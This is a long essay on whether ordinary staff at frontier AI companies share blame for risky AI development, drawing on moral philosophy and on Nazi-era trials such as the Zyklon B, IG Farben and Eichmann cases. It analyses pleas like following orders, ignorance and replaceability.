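# The cog-in-the-machine defense and the responsibility of ordinary staff in AI companies

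## What the cog-in-the-machine defense claims

The cog-in-the-machine defense, or cog defense, is the claim that a person is not to blame for a harm because they were a minor, replaceable part of an organization that others directed. Defendants have offered it in war-crimes trials and corporate fraud cases. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence too. Some frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) say their technology could kill people on a vast scale, and they keep building it partly because their rivals do. Boards and chief executives make the major decisions, but engineers, researchers and operations workers with no authority over company strategy do the work that produces the models. Whether these rank-and-file staff share the blame for the danger depends a good deal on how strong the cog defense is.

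The cog-in-the-machine defense combines at least six claims: I was following orders; it was my job; I did not know; my part was too small to matter; someone else would have done it; I could not afford to refuse. People usually present these as a single plea, but a person can be right about one and wrong about another. Each therefore needs to be judged separately, which requires defining a few terms.

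### Justification, excuse and mitigation

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1957), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways of answering an accusation. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but does not accept full responsibility for it, or any. Austin's example is a dropped tea tray. "An emotional storm was about to break out" justifies the crash, while "there was a wasp" only excuses it. He had more trouble placing mitigation, a reason that lowers blame without removing it, which "hovers uneasily between partial justification and partial excuse". He also thought that few excuses clear anyone completely, since a guest who blames a broken dish on clumsiness, for example, still admits to being clumsy.

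Justifications and excuses both clear a person of blame, and Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, notes that people have found it hard to agree on exactly what separates them. The difference still matters in practice for AI staff. A researcher with a justification may carry on with her work, but if she has only an excuse, the work is still wrong and somebody ought to stop it, even though nobody should blame her.

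### The two conditions of blame

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an act only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). On one standard account, given in the encyclopedia's entry *Moral Responsibility*, control means that the person could have done otherwise.

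The knowledge condition has more parts. Suppose John presses a button on a gym wall that starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. For us to blame John, it seems he must have been aware of what the button does, what makes pressing it wrong, what might follow, and what else he could have done. Philosophers disagree about how precisely he must have foreseen the consequences. Some require him to have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred (a broken arm), while others require only that he foresaw that someone might get hurt. An engineer who fears that a future model could get many people killed, but has no clear picture of how, meets only the looser standard.

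Most accounts of the condition do not require certainty. The encyclopedia describes a case from the philosopher Gideon Rosen in which a man poisons his wife with arsenic he bought from a notorious liar. He had no good grounds for believing the powder was arsenic, so he did not strictly know it, but he seems no less guilty. By the same reasoning, an engineer who believes her work is seriously dangerous does not escape blame just because nobody can yet prove the danger.

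### The six claims

People who say "I was following orders" are making the plea of superior orders, which is that they acted on the instructions of someone with authority over them. Most of them intend it as an excuse. They claim that they don't meet the control condition because the will behind the act was someone else's. The plea can also serve as a justification, in which they argue that obeying a legitimate authority is right because organizations would stop working if every member reopened every decision. The excuse is weak for a software engineer, because her manager can fire her but can't punish her as an army punishes a soldier.

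"It was my job" is a justification that relies on role morality, the view that holding an office can permit or require acts that would otherwise be wrong. Devitt (2022), who writes about soldiers working alongside AI systems, draws on a division from the ethics of war in which nations answer for the decision to fight and soldiers for how they fight. An AI company could claim a similar split, with executives answering for whether to build the model and engineers for building it well. But Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, argue that a task properly belongs to a role only if it does not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example is an engineer told to deliver on time at the expense of acceptable safety. If they are right, having the job does not settle whether the work is justified for staff who think the schedule itself is dangerous.

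When it is true, "I did not know" is the strongest excuse of the six. Large companies often make it true through compartmentalization, dividing information so that each worker learns only what their own task needs. But people can also cause their own ignorance. Devitt holds that an uninformed person is blameless unless their own actions kept them uninformed, most clearly through willful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of confirming what one already believes is probably true. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, goes further for people in charge. He holds them responsible even for a mistake they did not foresee, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because everyone had strong incentives to finish fast. Some philosophers reject this broader standard and argue that a person is to blame for their ignorance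 only if it traces back to an earlier act they knew was wrong, a condition that few people's ignorance meets.

"My part was too small to matter" can mean either that the person caused nothing or that a small part earns only a small share of blame. The first claim would be a complete defense. However, Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory on which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, and small contributions easily meet that test. An engineer whose files made no difference to what the model could do might have a complete defense, but most people on a training run are not in that position. They can still make the second claim, which reduces their blame but does not remove it.

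People offer "someone else would have done it" as an excuse, and sometimes as a justification, when they add that the replacement would have been more careless. Thompson objects that if the excuse works for one person, it works in turn for each substitute, so nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary to the outcome had no substitute been waiting. Hannah Arendt, writing about the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (republished in 2023), wrote that a court can also ask why the defendant became a cog or remained one. I think the plea still has some force on the separate question of what refusing would achieve, but how much depends on the facts.

 

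Some staff are easy to replace, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes AI companies competing for leading talent with ever-growing pay packages, which companies do not usually offer to people they can easily replace.

A person who says "I could not afford to refuse" is pleading necessity or duress, meaning that refusing would have brought them such serious harm that they had no real choice. This plea is an excuse if the threat was grave enough and mitigation otherwise. Thompson compares officials who say "I had no choice" to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain does choose, but between bad options, and a fair judge considers which options he really had. AI researchers who would lose their salary or their right to stay in the country would have claims to mitigation of varying strength, but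 few would have a claim to a full excuse.

### The problem of many hands

The six claims become harder to answer when many people can make them at once. In a hypothetical case, a data engineer assembles the training text for an AI model, including a large store of code for breaking into computers. A training researcher finds a method that makes the model much better at long, complicated tasks. Their team lead, under pressure to match a rival's launch, cuts the safety testing from four weeks to one. The chief executive approves the release after reading a two-page summary that doesn't mention the shortened testing. Some months later, a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die.

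Suppose patients die because of an AI model. The engineer did not know how capable the model would become, the researcher did not decide to release it, the team lead was working to a deadline someone else had set, and the chief executive did not know about the testing. Each of them has a true excuse. This is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a little to an outcome. Thompson named it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which is about government. He thinks that blaming only individuals tends to punish people who could not have prevented the harm, and that blaming only the organization treats all its members alike, however much or little each did.

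Thompson's remedy is to describe the outcome more narrowly. Nobody in the example is obviously responsible for the deaths, but one identifiable person cut the testing, and a chief executive in a race should have expected such cuts and asked about them. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also think it too quick to conclude that joint action leaves individuals without responsibility. In other work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The hospital case looks like fragmented responsibility. Thompson concedes, though, that the size of the disaster can still exceed the sum of the individual shares.

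AI companies seem prone to gaps in responsibility. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) describes engineers who may see their responsibility as ending with a product's quality and safety, and who expect managers or ethics staff to deal with wider harms. Managers may focus on revenue, and the ethicists may be outside advisers without a real say. The paper is a review that offers possible explanations for how these gaps could arise, and it does not measure how often they do.

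### Race-driven risk

Race-driven risk is danger that arises or grows because AI companies hurry or cut precautions to keep up with rivals, and no single company controls it. In its charter, OpenAI expresses concern about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* recounts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the race mathematically. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on research. Arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what all of them have at stake. Because each lab gains from its own speed and shares the hazard with everyone, the labs go faster than they would under a common rule. In the cases the paper calibrates, adding labs raises the total risk,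 and a voluntary accord that leaves each lab free to set its research share does not slow the race. Because the paper tunes the model so that racing labs put half their computing power into research, the result illustrates a mechanism but does not measure how fast real companies are racing.

An executive who says that a rival would build the technology anyway is making the replaceability claim on behalf of a whole company. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses hypothetical companies racing to build software emulations of human brains, and points out that such reasoning is self-fulfilling because companies that all act on it create the race that each of them fears. The claim can still be true for one company, since the others may well carry on. But because the companies create the race together, the pressure on staff comes partly from their own employers' choices.

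### Two ways in which AI is a hard case

The catastrophe that people fear from AI has not happened and may never happen. People usually assign blame by starting from a harm and working back to whoever caused it, which is why legal liability needs an actual harm, as Porter and colleagues note. Today, staff could deserve blame for helping to expose others to a risk, much as a driver who speeds past a school does wrong even if no child steps out. But the driver's risk is familiar and easy to estimate, whereas AI researchers disagree widely about the risk from their work. Some sincerely believe their work makes a catastrophe less likely.

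Building frontier models is also lawful. Courts that have rejected the cog defense were judging acts they held to be crimes, and a crime gives an employee a fairly clear signal to stop, which an AI engineer doesn't have. Lawfulness doesn't settle the moral question, because according to Porter and colleagues a person can be morally accountable for falling short of a standard of care that no statute contains. But it does make honest disagreement about that standard far more likely, which is relevant to blame.

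### Who should carry the blame

One view blames the people who make the decisions. Executives and boards have the authority, see the most information and could change the plan, and blaming subordinates can become a way to protect their superiors. Porter and colleagues describe how blame for accidents with AI systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. But this view also excuses a senior researcher who understands the danger better than her board does and without whom the work would stall.

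Others extend blame to everyone who knowingly contributes. The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further with his idea of distributed moral responsibility, which by default holds every causally relevant actor fully responsible, whatever they intended and however many others were involved. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies this idea to people who build AI hacking tools and finds a practical limit. The builders may be unable to foresee or prevent what happens once a user swaps in a different model, which weakens the case for blaming them, although they remain part of the cause. The same limit would weaken the case for blaming many junior staff at AI companies.

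The remaining view is that blame comes in degrees. It fits the two conditions best, since people can know more or less and have more or less room to act otherwise, and Thompson says expressly that the second can determine how responsible someone is. Its defenders must explain how to set the degrees and whether a tiny share of responsibility for an enormous harm is still a tiny responsibility. Much of the disagreement about AI staff is about this last question.

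### Four questions

To place a particular person on such a scale, one can ask what rank they held, what they knew, what they could change, and what refusing would have cost them. What a person knew bears directly on the knowledge condition of blame. Influence and the cost of refusing are both aspects of control, because a person may be free to refuse and have no effect, or be able to stop a project only at ruinous cost to themselves. Rank matters because duties come with it: an executive who never asked about testing has neglected something that was his to ask about. The questions apply as well to a chemist in a wartime factory or a bank manager as to the four people in the hospital example, whose answers might look like this:

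| Person | Rank | Knowledge | Influence | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | No authority over others | Knew what the data contained, not what the model could do | Could raise a concern; easy to replace | Loss of job and perhaps of a work visa |
| Training researcher | No authority, high standing | Saw the model's abilities jump | Could withhold a method that few others could supply | Loss of shares not yet hers |
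| Team lead | Manages the team | Knew that the testing was cut short | Could insist on four weeks or report the cut | Damage to career; other employers would hire her |
| Chief executive | Final authority | Read a summary and could have asked for more | Could delay the release | Anger from investors and ground lost to a rival |

Influence doesn't always match rank. The researcher in the table manages nobody, but she could slow the project more by leaving than her team lead could. Influence also depends on how many people act together, which is one reason the staff resignations of 2026 drew attention. Fifty data engineers who refuse in the same week might delay a release, even though one who refuses alone may change nothing.

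## The Zyklon B and IG Farben trials: following orders inside a company

Most of the law on superior orders comes from war-crimes trials, whose defendants were mostly soldiers, police or government officials. But in the late 1940s, Allied courts in Germany also tried businessmen. Some had supplied poison gas to the SS, the Nazi organization that ran the concentration camps, and others had used forced labor in their factories. The judges had to decide how far orders, ignorance and fear excuse people who work for a private company, from its owner down to a technician.

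### The rule on superior orders

The Allies tried the main Nazi leaders under the Nuremberg Charter of 1945. Article 8, printed in *Nuremberg Charter excerpts*, held a defendant responsible for what he did even if he had obeyed his government or a superior, but it let the judges reduce his punishment if justice required it. Under Article 7, high office neither freed a defendant from responsibility nor reduced his punishment.

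In its 1946 judgment, the International Military Tribunal, which applied the Charter, agreed that an order to kill or torture had never been a defense for a soldier. But it added that the true test was "not the existence of the order, but whether moral choice was in fact possible". Under that test, a judge has to consider what would have happened to the man if he had refused.

In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, included the test in Principle IV of its Nuremberg Principles. A person who acts on orders remains responsible "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The United Nations' *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law* notes that this differs slightly in substance from Article 8. Read literally, Principle IV implies that someone with no moral choice is not responsible at all, which Article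 8 did not allow. Neither text specifies how bad the consequences of refusing must be to count in the person's favor.

The Rome Statute of 1998, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, has a narrower rule. Under Article 33, obedience clears a person only if they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Lawyers usually take "not manifestly unlawful" to mean that the illegality was not obvious to an ordinary person. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defense is available mainly for war crimes. A separate article covers duress, which requires a threat of death or serious bodily harm.

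American judges had already reasoned in a similar way at the trial of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS squads that shot Jews and others in occupied Eastern Europe. The Nuremberg Military Tribunal held that a subordinate could not claim ignorance if the act was manifestly beyond his superior's authority to order. A man who pleaded duress also had to show that obeying did not cause disproportionately more harm than refusing would have.

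### The Zyklon B trial

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a firm that supplied Zyklon B, a prussic-acid gas for killing lice and other vermin. According to *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), the UN War Crimes Commission's law report, prosecutors accused them of supplying gas for the extermination of Allied prisoners, "well knowing" its purpose. The firm was the exclusive agent for the region east of the Elbe. It took the orders, and the manufacturer shipped most of the gas directly to customers. According to the prosecution, shipments to Auschwitz had reached nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

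None of the three pleaded superior orders. They all said they had not known.

Bruno Tesch ran the firm and became its sole owner in 1942, according to his sworn statement in The National Archives in Britain. Three of his employees gave evidence about what he knew. Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper, said he had found a travel report in which Tesch described a meeting with senior army officers. In Sehm's account of the report, the officers told Tesch that burying Jews after shooting them was becoming unhygienic, and Tesch proposed killing people with prussic acid in closed rooms, as his firm killed vermin, and offered to train the SS. Erna Biagini, a stenographer, remembered a report stating that the gas could be used on human beings. Another stenographer, Anna Uenzelmann, said Tesch had told her in 1942 that the gas was being used on people and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of it.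 His lawyer argued that a man as careful as Tesch would not have left a state secret in an open office file, and that supplying a product with legitimate uses was not a war crime.

The case against Karl Weinbacher, Tesch's deputy, was much thinner. Weinbacher was the firm's *Procurist*, an employee with legal power to act for the owner, and he ran the business when Tesch was traveling, which was up to 200 days a year. No witness had told him about the killing or seen him read about it. C. L. Stirling, the judge advocate, who advised the court's officers on the law, acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Weinbacher knew. He said the prosecution relied on "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm itself", meaning that a competent manager with access to all the books would have noticed how much gas was going to Auschwitz. But he also asked the officers whether Weinbacher,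 who earned commission on profits, would really have kept watching the figures for a less profitable side of the business.

Joachim Drosihn was a zoologist and the firm's senior gassing technician. He fumigated ships and checked delousing chambers, including some in the Sachsenhausen and Ravensbrück camps, and had nothing to do with sales. He testified that he had once told Tesch of seeing things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity, so he knew that something was badly wrong there, whether or not he knew about the gassing. Stirling told the officers to consider whether Drosihn could have influenced or prevented the transfer of gas to Auschwitz. If he could not, knowing how the gas was used could not make him guilty.

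The court acquitted Drosihn and convicted Tesch and Weinbacher. The law report gives no reasons for the verdicts, so the officers may have thought that Drosihn had no influence, or doubted that he knew. Stirling's direction is therefore weak as a precedent. It is still a clear statement that knowledge alone does not make an employee an accomplice, although German courts were later stricter with concentration-camp clerks. The direction also doesn't settle the moral question. Drosihn could have left a firm whose customers he had seen abusing prisoners, even if his departure would not have stopped any shipments.

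Weinbacher's lawyer, Dr. Stumme, argued that his client was only an employee, like Sehm and Biagini, and that nobody had charged them despite what they claimed to have known. By his own account, Sehm had written down what he read in the travel report and then burned the note the next day on a friend's advice. The best answer to Stumme is that the bookkeeper and the stenographer could not approve an order for gas, while Weinbacher confirmed orders, and so had control over the supply, whenever Tesch was away.

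After the verdict, the lawyers made several of the pleas that make up the cog defense. Tesch's lawyer said that if his client had known, he had acted under enormous pressure from the SS, that the SS would have got its way without him, and that he was an unimportant accessory. Weinbacher's lawyer said that an employee might have thought the use of the gas was Tesch's responsibility, and that the SS would have handed Weinbacher to the Gestapo, the secret police, if he had refused to supply it. These pleas were hard to reconcile with the men's sworn evidence that they hadn't known how the gas was being used, since they would then have had no reason to refuse. The court sentenced both men to death, and the British authorities executed them.

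### What the IG Farben board knew about the gas

Zyklon B came up again in Nuremberg, where American judges held twelve more trials after the trial of the main Nazi leaders. IG Farben was a German chemical company with 187,700 staff in 1942. Prosecutors indicted 24 of its managers, one of whom was too ill to be tried. In *The IG Farben Trial* (1948), the US Military Tribunal Nuremberg acquitted the other 23 of the charges over the gas.

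Farben owned 42.5 percent of Degesch, the company that marketed Zyklon B, and three defendants sat on its eleven-member board. But the board rarely met, and the reports it received contained little. Degesch's manager, Gerhard Peters, testified that in the summer of 1943 an SS man named Gerstein had sworn him to secrecy on pain of death before telling him about the extermination program. Peters said he had kept the secret from the board. The judges accepted that the directors did not know. They made no finding that the directors should have asked more questions.

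The Farben judges also held that neither the volume of gas shipped nor its delivery to concentration camps was enough to prove knowledge, because crowded camps with poor sanitation obviously needed insecticide. In Hamburg, the prosecution had asked the court to draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Tesch's conviction is compatible with the Farben ruling, since witnesses said he had spoken or written about the killing. It is harder to see how Weinbacher's conviction would have survived the Farben judges' standard of proof.

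### When necessity excused an industrialist

The larger issue at the Farben trial was forced labor. During the war, German industry used millions of foreign workers, prisoners of war and concentration-camp inmates, and the government set production quotas that companies could not meet without them. The managers pleaded necessity, saying they could have been sent to a concentration camp or killed if they had refused.

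The year before, another panel of American judges had accepted this plea from four of the six defendants in the trial of the steel and coal magnate Friedrich Flick and five associates, which ran from April to December 1947 according to the UN War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949). The judges denied it to Flick and his associate Weiss because Weiss, with Flick's approval, had sought a larger quota of freight cars than the government required and had obtained Russian prisoners to build them. The judges found that these steps came from the plant management and "were not taken as a result of compulsion or fear", as quoted by the Nuremberg Military Tribunal that later tried the Krupp managers.

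The Nuremberg Military Tribunal in the Farben case turned this into a general rule. It held that an order that leaves a person no moral choice is a complete defense, not just grounds for a lighter sentence. But the defense is not available to someone who was responsible for the order or its execution, did more than it required, or acted on his own initiative.

To apply the rule, the judges looked closely at what each man had done. In 1940 the Economics Ministry told Farben to pick a site in Silesia for a new synthetic-rubber plant, and the company chose Auschwitz on the recommendation of Otto Ambros, its rubber expert. The judges found that the supply of prisoners from the camp there was an important factor in the choice, though perhaps not the deciding one. Farben owned and financed the plant. When the camp commandant was reluctant to let his prisoners work on the site, Farben officials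 pressed for them, and the company later paid for a separate camp, Monowitz, to house them. When prisoners became too weak or ill to work, the SS sent many of them to the gas chambers at Birkenau. The judges held that nobody had forced Farben to take the prisoners and that the managers behind the project could not plead necessity.

The outcome on the forced-labor charge was as follows.

| Defendants | Position | Finding on forced labor | Result |
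|---|---|---|---|
| Ambros, Buetefisch, Duerrfeld | Planned and built the Auschwitz plant | Took the initiative in getting prisoners | Guilty: 8, 6 and 8 years |
| Ter Meer | Ambros's superior | Must have known of the plan and had the greatest authority over it | Guilty: 7 years, also covering plunder |
| Krauch | Government plenipotentiary for chemicals | Willingly allocated forced workers | Guilty: 6 years |
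| Eight other members of the Technical Committee | Ran Farben's plants | Knew of forced labor, but no proof that they sought it | Not guilty |
| Seven other managing-board members | Finance, sales, law and other duties | Knew of forced labor, but had no proven part in obtaining it | Not guilty |
| Gattineau, von der Heyde, Kugler | Below the managing board | No substantial evidence against them | Not guilty |

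A letter Carl Krauch wrote in January 1944, praising "the initiative displayed by my staff in the procurement of labor", helped to convict him. Walter Duerrfeld's sentence is more relevant to staff below the top. He was the chief engineer on the Auschwitz site and later its construction manager. Although he did not sit on the managing board, he received eight years, and no one in the trial received a longer sentence. The chairman of the board, Hermann Schmitz, was acquitted on this charge and got four years for plunder.

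The judges excused the eight plant managers because of the pressure on each plant, not because they were ignorant. A witness from the Technical Committee's own office said that its members certainly knew about the camp inmates and forced workers, and that they had approved money for barracks for 160,000 foreign laborers. But government inspectors supervised production and labor in detail, and Hitler had threatened uncooperative managers with severe punishment. The judges thought the government would have treated a refusal as treasonous sabotage. They also held that a manager did not have to assume that his colleagues elsewhere were exceeding their orders, so the company's decentralized structure protected managers who had voted for the Auschwitz budget.

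The court convicted thirteen men and acquitted ten, figures that the historian Lindner confirms. Nine of the thirteen, including ter Meer, who was convicted on both charges, were guilty of plundering property in occupied countries. One of the nine, the sales manager Hans Kugler, had helped to force French dye companies to give Farben a controlling share of their industry. The judges accepted that he had acted under two directors with far more authority, but convicted him because he knew the French had not freely agreed and had himself arranged for the military authorities to apply pressure. He was sentenced to eighteen months, while Georg von Schnitzler, one of the two directors, got five years. The judges held that Heinrich Gattineau's mere presence at meetings where others reported on such deals was not enough to convict him.

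Some people who may have been just as involved were never tried. Nine Farben officials and engineers attended the first construction meeting for Auschwitz, but prosecutors charged only Ambros and Duerrfeld. Chief engineer Santo, who shared the general planning with Duerrfeld and had attended an earlier meeting about using camp prisoners as builders, was not tried. We therefore cannot tell from the trial record how the judges would have treated an ordinary engineer who followed the plans.

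### The disagreement among the judges

Paul Hebert, one of the Farben judges, thought the majority had been far too lenient. He would have convicted 20 of the 23 defendants over forced labor, including every defendant from the managing board. He did not deny the terror in Germany, but he argued that it had not caused the managers' decisions, since they needed workers and the government's program supplied them. "The will of the actors coincided with the will of those controlling the government," he wrote in his dissent, published by the Nuremberg Military Tribunal. On this reasoning, a threat does not excuse someone who would have done the same thing without it.

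The judges in the Krupp case also rejected the plea of necessity. Twelve officials of the Krupp steel and arms company stood trial, and the court convicted eleven. Its work ended on 31 July 1948, according to Vanderbilt University. The court drew on ordinary criminal law, where a typical case of necessity is two shipwrecked sailors clinging to something that will hold only one. German law required a present danger to the life or limb of the defendant or his relatives. The Anglo-American rule required a serious and irreparable evil, no other way out, and a response proportionate to the danger. The judges were fairly lenient on the burden of proof, requiring a defendant to offer only enough evidence of necessity to raise a reasonable doubt.

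The defense still failed for Krupp's managers. The Nuremberg Military Tribunal observed that they had influential friends, and that in a concentration camp they would have been no worse off than the thousands of workers they exposed every day to starvation, air raids and death. The Farben majority made no such proportionality argument. If it had compared what the plant managers risked with what the workers suffered, some of the acquittals would have been much harder to justify.

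### Employees who can resign

Suppose a manager at an AI company tells an engineer to finish training a model that she thinks is dangerous. She can resign without being arrested, so she risks far less than the threats that persuaded the Flick and Farben judges. She would also fail the first condition of Article 33, because an employee is not legally obliged to obey in the way a soldier is.

In another respect the engineer is better placed than the German managers, because her instructions are lawful. At the Einsatzgruppen trial, the Nuremberg Military Tribunal told a defense lawyer that the clause on superior orders concerned orders to commit a crime. An act that is not a crime does not need to be excused by superior orders. So these trials do not show that AI staff are guilty of anything, and an engineer cannot clear herself by showing that her case is unlike Duerrfeld's. The trials are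 useful mainly for the distinctions the judges had to draw.

The distinction between compliance and initiative carries over best to AI companies. Two team leads might each cut a model's safety testing from four weeks to one. The first does it after an executive insists on an earlier release date and overrules her written objection. The second suggests the cut himself because he wants to beat a rival's launch. Both contribute to the same risk, but the second has much less of an excuse. Hebert's point would also apply to a third lead who is told to cut the testing but would have done so anyway.

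Initiative is hard to use as a measure of blame inside AI companies because they hire researchers to show it. A researcher who invents a better training method has usually gone beyond anything a manager told her to do. The test would therefore put more blame on inventive senior researchers than on people doing assigned tasks. That seems right if the researchers understand the danger, but they can also use initiative to make a model safer, and the Farben rule concerned only initiative in the wrongdoing.

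The rule also bears on companies that say competition forces them to hurry. Flick and Weiss lost their defense because they sought more production than the government demanded, to keep a plant near full capacity. An AI executive who cut testing more than was needed to keep up with a rival would be in a similar position. Even if the cut was needed, the defense could still fail, because the Farben judges denied the plea to people who had helped create the compulsion, and AI companies together create the race that puts pressure on them. This is only an analogy, since market pressure was not the sort of threat the judges had in mind.

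The comparison is weakest on knowledge. The Hamburg charge required that the men knew the gas was for killing people, and the killing was already happening, whereas AI engineers have only beliefs about a future risk. Like Zyklon B, their models have ordinary uses, and most customers will use them for those. The law on carelessness fits this situation better than the law on accomplices to a known crime.

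### Personal liability for careless work

Under the common law, an employee is personally liable for their own torts (civil wrongs, such as negligence, for which a victim can claim damages), even if they were acting within the scope of their job or on their employer's instructions, unless a statute provides otherwise. Section 7.01 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets out this rule. The Restatement is an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but are not bound by it.

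For example, a manager tells a technician to disable the motion sensor on a factory robot because it keeps stopping production. The technician knows that visitors walk past the robot, but disables the sensor, and the robot breaks a visitor's arm. The visitor can sue the company, which is liable for its employees' negligence at work. She can also sue the technician, who cannot use the instruction as a defense. She will probably sue the company, because it has more money.

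Under this rule, the technician is liable only because he personally failed to take reasonable care toward the visitor. This limit matters for large projects. A colleague who ordered the robot's spare parts is not liable merely for working on the same project, and neither is someone who broke only a duty owed to the employer. Instructions can also matter indirectly. If the manager had said the area was closed to visitors, and the technician had good reason to believe it, disabling the sensor might not have been careless.

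An AI engineer who disabled a safeguard knowing that the model was about to be released to the public would be closer to the technician than one who improved the model's general abilities. Even then, a victim would have to show that the engineer personally owed a duty of care to strangers and that the injury was foreseeable, which would be hard if a criminal had misused the model to cause it. But the victim would not have to show that the engineer had committed a crime, or that the instruction was manifestly unlawful. Under this rule, employees of any rank are liable for their own carelessness, whereas laws such as Britain's Senior Managers Regime assign responsibility to named executives.

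## Eichmann and the camp clerks: whether a small part is an excuse

At the Zyklon B trial, the judge advocate told the court that an employee who could not influence the supply of gas could not be guilty merely because he knew how it was used. Judges in Jerusalem, and much later in Germany, were less lenient toward defendants who said they had played minor parts in a large organization. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who reported on the Jerusalem trial for *The New Yorker*, argued that the plea has no place in a courtroom.

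The defendants in these cases took part in genocide. Building AI models is lawful, and many of the people doing it believe it will benefit others. The comparison does not equate the two. The cases are useful because the judges had to explain when a person is still responsible for a small contribution to an enormous harm.

### Eichmann's plea

Adolf Eichmann ran the section of the Nazi security headquarters that organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Israeli agents abducted him from Argentina in May 1960, and in 1961 a Jerusalem court convicted him on all 15 counts and sentenced him to death. Israel's Supreme Court rejected his appeal, and he was executed just before midnight on 31 May 1962, according to the International Crimes Database's *Attorney General v. Adolf Eichmann*.

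Eichmann claimed that he had only prepared timetables for the trains. In a handwritten plea for clemency, quoted in DW's *Israel releases Nazi Eichmann's plea for clemency* (2016), he also wrote that he had never given an order in his own name and that the court should have distinguished the responsible leaders from people like him, "mere instruments in the hands of the leaders".

The District Court of Jerusalem did not believe Eichmann's story about timetables. It found that his main work was "obtaining the Jews to fill" the freight cars, and that his duties changed with what each country required. The judges also quoted a passage in which he called the early transports from Holland marvelous. He had admitted at trial that the passage was substantially correct, and the court took it as evidence of "complete identification with his work".

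The judges added that the plea would have failed even if it had been true. In their *Sentencing* statement, they held that for each train he sent to a death camp, Eichmann was "not one iota less" responsible than the person who pushed the victims into the gas chambers. They would have imposed the maximum penalty even on a man who had obeyed blindly. The Nuremberg Charter, by contrast, had allowed judges to reduce a sentence if the defendant had acted on superior orders.

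On appeal, Eichmann's lawyer argued that the deportations were acts of the German state and that only the state could answer for them. In its *Eichmann Appeals Judgement* (1962), the Supreme Court of Israel compared him to someone who commits an offense in the interests of a corporation and may not "hide behind the collective responsibility of the corporation". It also noted that the Nazis never put the extermination program into a law and took care to hide it, which suggested they knew it was criminal.

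### Arendt's answer

Arendt agreed that the judges should ignore the cog theory, but she thought it was partly true. Political scientists who describe how a bureaucracy works have to treat its members as replaceable, and in that setting it is true that "somebody else could and would have" done it. She accepted that in Nazi Germany everyone except Hitler was a cog. But a court tries a named person for a particular act. When that person blames the system, the court asks why he became a cog or remained one. To shift the blame, he has to name other people, who may then become defendants too.

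She still thought the system mattered as a circumstance. Judges may treat a defendant's poverty as mitigation but not as an excuse, and she thought they should treat life under a dictatorship the same way.

Arendt's most ambitious argument was that adults who obey a policy are supporting it. In the speech she thought the Jerusalem judges should have given, which closes *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she wrote that "in politics obedience and support are the same". A small child who refuses to cooperate becomes helpless, but when adults refuse, their leader becomes helpless. The right question about an adult who carried out a policy is therefore why he supported it.

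The argument is persuasive about people who could have left. It is less convincing about people who obeyed under threat, since someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint is not supporting the robber. It also barely accounts for people who support an organization in general but object to one of its decisions, such as an engineer who thinks her company does valuable work but is releasing its next model too soon.

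Arendt recognized one complete excuse, powerlessness, but she offered it to people who had withdrawn from public life and done nothing to resist, in answer to the charge that they had been irresponsible. Being unable to stop a crime does not excuse someone for helping to commit it.

Many officials answered that they had stayed in their jobs to prevent something worse. Arendt replied that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil. She added that the Nazi government had relied on this habit of mind, introducing its measures against Jews step by step while officials accepted each one for fear that refusing would make things worse. Her reply is a good reason to distrust the argument, especially from someone who can't name anything he prevented, but it does not rule out that some people who stayed did reduce the harm.

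### Was Eichmann a cog?

Arendt portrayed Eichmann as a man who did not think about what he was doing. The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth disputes this in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), using his writings and recorded conversations from Argentina, where he spent time with other former Nazis. In those conversations he said he had been no ordinary recipient of orders and that he regretted that the extermination had not been complete. In her account, he was partly performing when he appeared as a dull functionary at his trial in Jerusalem.

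The historian Ruth Bettina Birn argues in *Fifty Years After* that the prosecution exaggerated Eichmann's role in the Holocaust, for political reasons and out of ignorance. Eichmann could still have been a fanatic, even if he was less powerful than the prosecution claimed.

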